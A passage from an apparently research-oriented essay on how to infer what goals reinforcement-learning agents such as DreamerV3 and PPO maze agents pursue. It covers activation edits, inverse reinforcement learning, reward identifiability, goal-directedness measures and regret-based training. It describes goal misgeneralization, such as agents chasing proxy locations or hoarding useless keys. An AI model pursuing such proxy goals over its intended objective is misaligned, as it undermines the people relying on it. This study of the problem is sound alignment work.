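The researcher also thought that a DreamerV3 agent with the same kind of network and settings would probably have a cheese vector, and that editing activations had a good chance of redirecting the agent. The researcher didn't know the algorithm in detail, and added that this prediction would change if the agent planned when it acted. The commenter confirmed that Dreamer doesn't do this, and agreed that cheese vectors were likely, either in the world model's latent state or in the actor. But the commenter expected most of the distance statistics not to carry over, since the agent would miss the cheese much less often.

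The commenter offered to bet or put up a small bounty, and pointed out that the code for both Dreamer and the maze was available. No one appears to have published a result.

My guess is closer to the researcher's. DreamerV3's rollouts would start from recorded mazes with the cheese in the same top-right region, so imagined returns would not train the actor to follow distant cheese any more than real returns trained the PPO agent to, even if the actor learned faster. Dreamer's latent state might help if it preserves the cheese's exact position, or hurt if the encoder fails on cheese in unfamiliar places. The experiment should include a PPO agent with memory, because otherwise it will be hard to tell whether imagination or the recurrent network caused any difference in behavior.

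### The objection that goals are not in the weights

All these methods assume that the network contains information about a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well some formal model of an agent fits the system, and another model could fit equally well.

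As part of their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear feedforward networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks easy enough to guarantee that the networks would learn them. They then gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which had to identify the task each network had learned. It did no better than chance, whether it was linear or nonlinear. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the result, but they favor the explanation that so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal that the weights contain no recognizable mark of it.

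This can happen in a network with two weights. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the two tasks require outputs of opposite sign.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output for an input of 1 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | A |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | A |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | B |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | B |

No linear classifier can sort the four networks in the table by their weights, although running each network once is enough to sort them. The problem is worse for larger networks, because reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the list of weights without changing the function the network computes, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

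So I don't think the experiment supports much of the conclusion. The weights determine everything a network does, and an investigator who has them can run the network. Testing each of the 1,000 networks on examples from both tasks would presumably have shown which task it had learned. The experiment showed a failure only in reading weights as a static list, and none of the methods above relies on that. Sobotka's masks and the maze edits compare a network with an altered version of itself, so it doesn't matter that another network might do the same job with different weights.

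A dictionary of goals probably wouldn't work across Dreamer agents. Agents trained from different random seeds differ in their latent codes as well as their actors, so a direction that represents a coin in one would probably mean nothing in another. Actors trained inside a single frozen world model, like the four that learned to reach different objects, share a latent code. Even then, it would be better to compare how the actors respond to the same latent states than to compare their weights.

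Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other arguments are harder to answer. One is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent, as with a mouse that searches for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. In the miniature actor, the weight of 8 multiplies the distance to whatever the encoder has marked as the coin. If the encoder marks any yellow patch as the coin, the actor follows yellow patches, but its weights are the same as those of an actor that follows coins. Inspecting the actor alone therefore can't show which one it follows, but we can find out by replacing the coin with a yellow square and running the whole agent.

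The other argument is about how finely to specify a goal. After the yellow square, one could try a gold ring, or a coin that is out of reach, and no list of swaps is complete. I accept this, but I still think some descriptions predict much better than others. Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach one colored shape, or two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never trained on. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

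Rajcic and Søgaard could accept that result, because they don't deny that such measures can be useful in the right setting. The result also illustrates their point about description. Brown and Young found that shape tended to matter more than color, so for an agent trained on red crosses, the descriptions "likes red crosses" and "likes crosses, and red things somewhat" may both fit most of its choices.

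## What tests of behavior can and cannot settle

Brown and Young fitted their object scores to their agents' choices, which is a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a reward function to produce behavior.

In the basic version, the investigator knows how the environment responds to every action and assumes that the agent acts optimally. A reward function R then explains a policy π if, in every state, no alternative action would earn more than the one the agent takes:

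$$Q_R^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

Q is the return from taking one action in state s and then following π. Suppose the actor in the training corridor always steps right. A reward function that gives 1 for the coin passes the test in cell 4, because stepping right earns 1 and stepping left first earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This reward function also passes in the other cells, but so do many others.

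### Using the agent's own simulator

To compute these returns, the investigator must know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A Dreamer agent includes a simulator that predicts this in the same latent states the actor takes as input.

The world model is also where the actor learned, so if that model is wrong, an investigator who uses the real dynamics can infer the wrong goal. In the corridor with the false shortcut, they would have to conclude that the actor values the left-hand wall, whereas under the world model's dynamics, valuing the coin is enough to explain every step.

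*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) estimates a reward in latent space from demonstrations in order to train an imitator. No one appears to have published work that estimates a trained Dreamer actor's reward in this way to find out what the actor pursues.

The method depends on predictions for actions the agent usually avoids, and these may be the model's least accurate. In *AnyGoal*, a world model trained on the Push-T task did poorly on the Avoid-T variant, even though that variant needs only familiar two-dimensional navigation. The investigator should therefore test the avoided actions in the real environment where possible.

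The assumption of optimal behavior also needs adjusting. DreamerV3's entropy bonus rewards some randomness, so a fully trained actor would choose each action with a probability that depends on its estimated return q:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q(s,a)}{\eta \max(1,S)}\right)$$

This follows from the actor's loss, with η and S as before and leaving aside the 1 percent of uniform randomness in its output. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning expects similar randomness. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) states its objective as

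$$\arg\max_r \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_{\pi}\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\right) \right\}$$

Here π_E is the observed policy and 𝓗 is entropy. The search favors rewards under which the observed policy scores high relative to the best alternative, with entropy counted as a benefit. The match with Dreamer is only approximate because Dreamer's returns omit the entropy bonuses of later steps.

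Imperfect training is harder to account for. Suppose an actor steps left from cell 2 in 30 percent of attempts because few of its rollouts passed through that cell. A flexible reward function could fit these steps as a mild attraction to cell 1. If later checkpoints, trained further on the same rewards, step left less often, the steps were probably errors.

### Rewards that no experiment can separate

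*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how far different kinds of data can narrow down a reward function. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited.

The simplest cause is scale. A coin worth 100 makes the same policy optimal as a coin worth 1.

Another cause is potential-based shaping. The investigator picks any function Φ of the state, sets it to zero once the episode has ended, and changes the reward for each step from s to s′:

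$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. This changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the training corridor, let Φ be the best achievable return from each cell: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
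|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 4, onto the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Left from cell 4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −0.154 |
| Left from cell 1, into the wall | 0 | −0.073 |

The shaped reward gives no reward for the coin and penalizes every step left, but it ranks all policies in this corridor exactly as the coin reward does. No amount of watching the agent there could therefore show whether its goal is to get the coin or only to avoid going left.

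The effect of moving the coin to cell 2 depends on how the investigator extends the shaped reward. If the investigator recomputes Φ as the best achievable return for the coin's new position, the reward penalizes steps away from the coin and remains equivalent to the original. If the reward still penalizes steps to the left, it specifies a different goal, and an agent starting in cell 3 will behave differently under it.

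### Rewards that new environments can separate

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity between rewards. The ambiguity is representational if the rewards lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible environment, and experimental if they do so in the environments tried so far but not in some other environment. More experiments can remove only experimental ambiguity.

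They consider only rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches, which excludes shaping of the kind in the table. The remaining representational ambiguity comes from multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding the same constant to every state's reward. A reward of zero everywhere also makes all behavior optimal, so no experiment can rule it out for an agent assumed to be optimal. Their proof covers environments that never end, but in the corridor, reaching the coin ends the episode, so adding a constant can change which policy is best.

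Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. In a grid with different walls, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. With a discount factor of 0.9, y's reward must then be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of x's.

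Amin and Singh simulated this on 10 by 10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. An algorithm chose the walls for each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Given the agent's full policy in 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27. The error was 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes, and above 5 for the best method that used a single maze.

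The simulated agent planned perfectly for the same reward in every maze, but a Dreamer actor is a fixed network whose behavior in a new environment may not fit any single reward function. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Testing it in more mazes would let us describe that mixture better, but would not reduce it to one goal.

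### Building a test that separates candidate goals

An investigator can apply the same principle by hand, starting with a list of the candidate goals and the possibility that the actor follows a fixed rule. Suppose that in the training corridor the wall beyond cell 5 is brick and the wall at the other end is plain. Four explanations then fit the actor's behavior there equally well. It could be seeking the coin, cell 5 or the brick wall, or it could always step right.

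The investigator then looks for layouts in which these explanations predict different first steps.

| Layout and start | Seeks coin | Seeks cell 5 | Seeks brick wall | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 2; start in cell 3 | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| Seven cells, coin in cell 7, brick at the right-hand end; start in cell 6 | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Coin in cell 5, brick at the left-hand end; start in cell 4 | Right | Right | Left | Right |

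Each layout isolates one candidate goal. An actor that steps right in all three would fit "always right", but it would also fit goals missing from the list, such as seeking a lamp over the right-hand end.

DreamerV3's actor always chooses actions with a little randomness, so one run per layout isn't enough. But a thousand runs from the same image only give a precise measurement of one set of action probabilities. To learn whether the preference is general, the investigator also has to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the floor's color or the corridor's length.

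The test also needs a control for competence. An actor that fails in a seven-cell corridor may fail because of the corridor's length rather than its goal. That explanation becomes less likely if the actor still reaches the coin from cell 3 of the same corridor when the coin is in cell 7, where every candidate goal except cell 5 requires stepping right. All these tests are easy to run in imagined rollouts, provided that the world model simulates the changed layouts correctly.

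Langosco and colleagues built several such tests for PPO agents. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem, except when it got stuck in a corner. It did so 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

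The agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red diagonal line is good evidence that its goal was not "reach a diagonal line". "Reach something yellow" is the natural alternative, but an agent that avoids red or seeks gems would make the same choice. Offering it a yellow line and a red gem would test whether it seeks gems, and replacing the red line with a blue one would test whether it avoids red. The result also doesn't generalize to all agents, since Brown and Young's relied more on shape than on color.

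For the maze agent that learned to go to the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region near that corner where the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew from size 1 to 16, the agent got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can evidently keep relying on an imperfect proxy through many training episodes in which the proxy is wrong.

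In another test, an agent came to treat a means to reward as something like an end. It collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return.

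In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, an agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display, leaving a chest unopened. This is hard to explain as cautious stockpiling, since the agent already had those keys. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A level with keys and no chests would be a useful further test.

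### Whether there is a goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning will return a reward function even for a system that has no goal. To address this, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare how well a trajectory fits an agent, which mostly takes the best action for some goal, and a device, which just follows a rule. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent after trajectory τ is

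$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Each p is an average over many candidates, which automatically penalizes an explanation that could have fitted almost anything.

Behavior in a simple environment like the corridor does little to show whether an actor has a goal. Suppose the actor steps right four times. It could be an agent whose goal is the right-hand end and which takes the best step with some unknown probability, or a device that steps right with some unknown probability. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the trajectory has a likelihood of 1/5 under both explanations, so it favors neither. Now suppose the route winds through four different kinds of junction. The device needs a separate probability for each, so the likelihood under that explanation falls to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, while the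 likelihood under the agent explanation remains 1/5.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether behavior can distinguish agents from devices in a grid world with four colored balloons as possible goals. Their test classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It also classified a system as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because no simple device would have reached the balloon at all.

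Whether a system's behavior is better explained as that of an agent or a device depends on which kinds of agents the investigator considers. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a system headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. The negative log-likelihood of its behavior, where lower means a better fit, was 64 for a device and 92 for an agent with one fixed goal. It fell to 30 when agents were allowed to change goals.

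Langosco and colleagues applied the comparison to goal misgeneralization. Their candidate goals were all the squares an agent could reach in a small maze.

| Behavior | Negative log-likelihood as agent | As device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
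| Gets stuck after its start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one that has broken down. But Langosco and colleagues point out that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

An actor can score highly without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Without search, the network only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights would. A goal could likewise be a short description of a Dreamer actor that doesn't plan.

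MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict behavior, instead of choosing between two categories. For a utility function U, which scores outcomes, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t \left[\ln \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. β sets how consistently the policy π_β pursues U, and |A| is the number of available actions. MEG therefore measures how much better one can predict the actions from the goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that chooses between two directions and always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it moves at random, it scores 0. Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also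 scores 0.69, since its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

The score depends on which situations the investigator tests. If the coin is always to the right, one step by an actor that always goes right scores 0.69 for both "get the coin" and "go right". If the coin is in cell 3 and the agent starts equally often in cells 2 and 4, the score stays at 0.69 for "go right" but drops to 0 for "get the coin".

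The result of a behavioral test also depends on which utility functions the investigator allows. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff, and widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The policies scored lower when measured against the true reward, because an easier task gives less evidence of purpose. The score stayed high when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function, because each policy headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behavior well.

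Computing the measure requires running other policies in the environment. A Dreamer world model can simulate these runs, though its errors can affect the result. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to define utilities over a network's hidden states. But in Dreamer, the recurrent state h is computed partly from the previous action, so a utility over h could reward "having just stepped right" and fit the actor perfectly without identifying any outcome it pursues. Utilities over decoded quantities, such as the positions of the agent and the coin, would be safer.

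### Mistakes that come from a false belief

An agent with a false belief can appear to lack a goal on all these measures. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell false beliefs from a lack of goals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, move through grids toward a goal square, and showed it the whole grid as text.

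Researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It recovered the rough positions of the agent and goal but few of the walls. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid and compared them with the model's moves. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed one. This share ranged from 37.4 to 88.4 percent across grid sizes and wall densities.

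Many moves that seem to ignore the goal may therefore have been sensible on an inaccurate map. I would treat the 57.9 percent as an upper estimate, because some bad moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance, particularly when two of the four directions are equally good. On the smallest grids, the model's moves also fit the true grid better overall than the reconstructed one (97.3 percent compared with 90.1). When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations to change the represented position of the agent or goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited all layers at once, so it is unclear whether the information the probe found drives the moves.

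False beliefs didn't explain all of the model's mistakes. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key.

The same check would be easier with Dreamer, which already has a decoder for its latent state. Suppose the coin is in cell 2 and the agent in cell 3, but the decoded image shows the coin in cell 5. A coin-seeker with this false belief would step right, but so would an actor that always goes right. The step is therefore not evidence for or against coin-seeking.

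To test whether the actor is heading for the coin or just heading right, the investigator could edit the latent state until the decoded coin is on the left, and see whether the actor turns around. Unlike a language model, Dreamer's actor receives the latent state as its only input, so the investigator knows where to make the edit.

The world model may also predict the wrong outcomes for some actions, as with the shortcut through the wall. These errors explain the actor's behavior only if the model made them while the actor was training.

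### Removing the ambiguity during training

A designer who can still change the training can make it harder for a proxy goal to survive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the gap between the best possible return in a layout θ and what the policy earns there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of layouts, so a rare layout that exposes the proxy has little effect on the average. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the layouts where the policy's return falls furthest below the best possible return. Against an actor that always steps right, the adversary would always pick the corridor with the coin in cell 2 and the agent in cell 3, and the actor's regret would be 1.

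Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available layouts. This version of the theorem assumes the policy can see the whole layout. An actor that always steps right can't meet that standard for any small ε.

Practical methods only approximate the adversary. One method stores layouts with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored layouts. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, both methods led PPO agents to pursue the cheese when 1 percent of the original layouts had it elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. With exact regret values instead of estimates, ACCEL worked in all three test environments even if only one layout in 100,000 distinguished the goals. If no original layout distinguished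 them, it worked only when its edits could create one that did.

Regret was hard to estimate in a version of the keys-and-chests game. The methods did not have the best possible return for each layout, so they used the highest return the agent had ever achieved there instead. When chests were rare, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the estimate missed much of the regret, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

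Dreamer might offer a better estimate of how much return the actor misses, because a planner can search the world model for a higher return than the actor gets. But if the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't really exist, the estimate would count that as missed return too, and the adversary would then select layouts where the model is wrong. Correcting those errors would require real episodes in the selected layouts.

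These methods also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual layouts. If training took place only in imagination and the reward predictor had learned to predict reward at the right-hand end, training on the layouts with the most regret would reinforce that proxy. The guarantee covers only the layouts the adversary can choose from. An adversary limited to mazes with yellow lines could never produce a maze with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, so an agent trained against it might still go to the gem.
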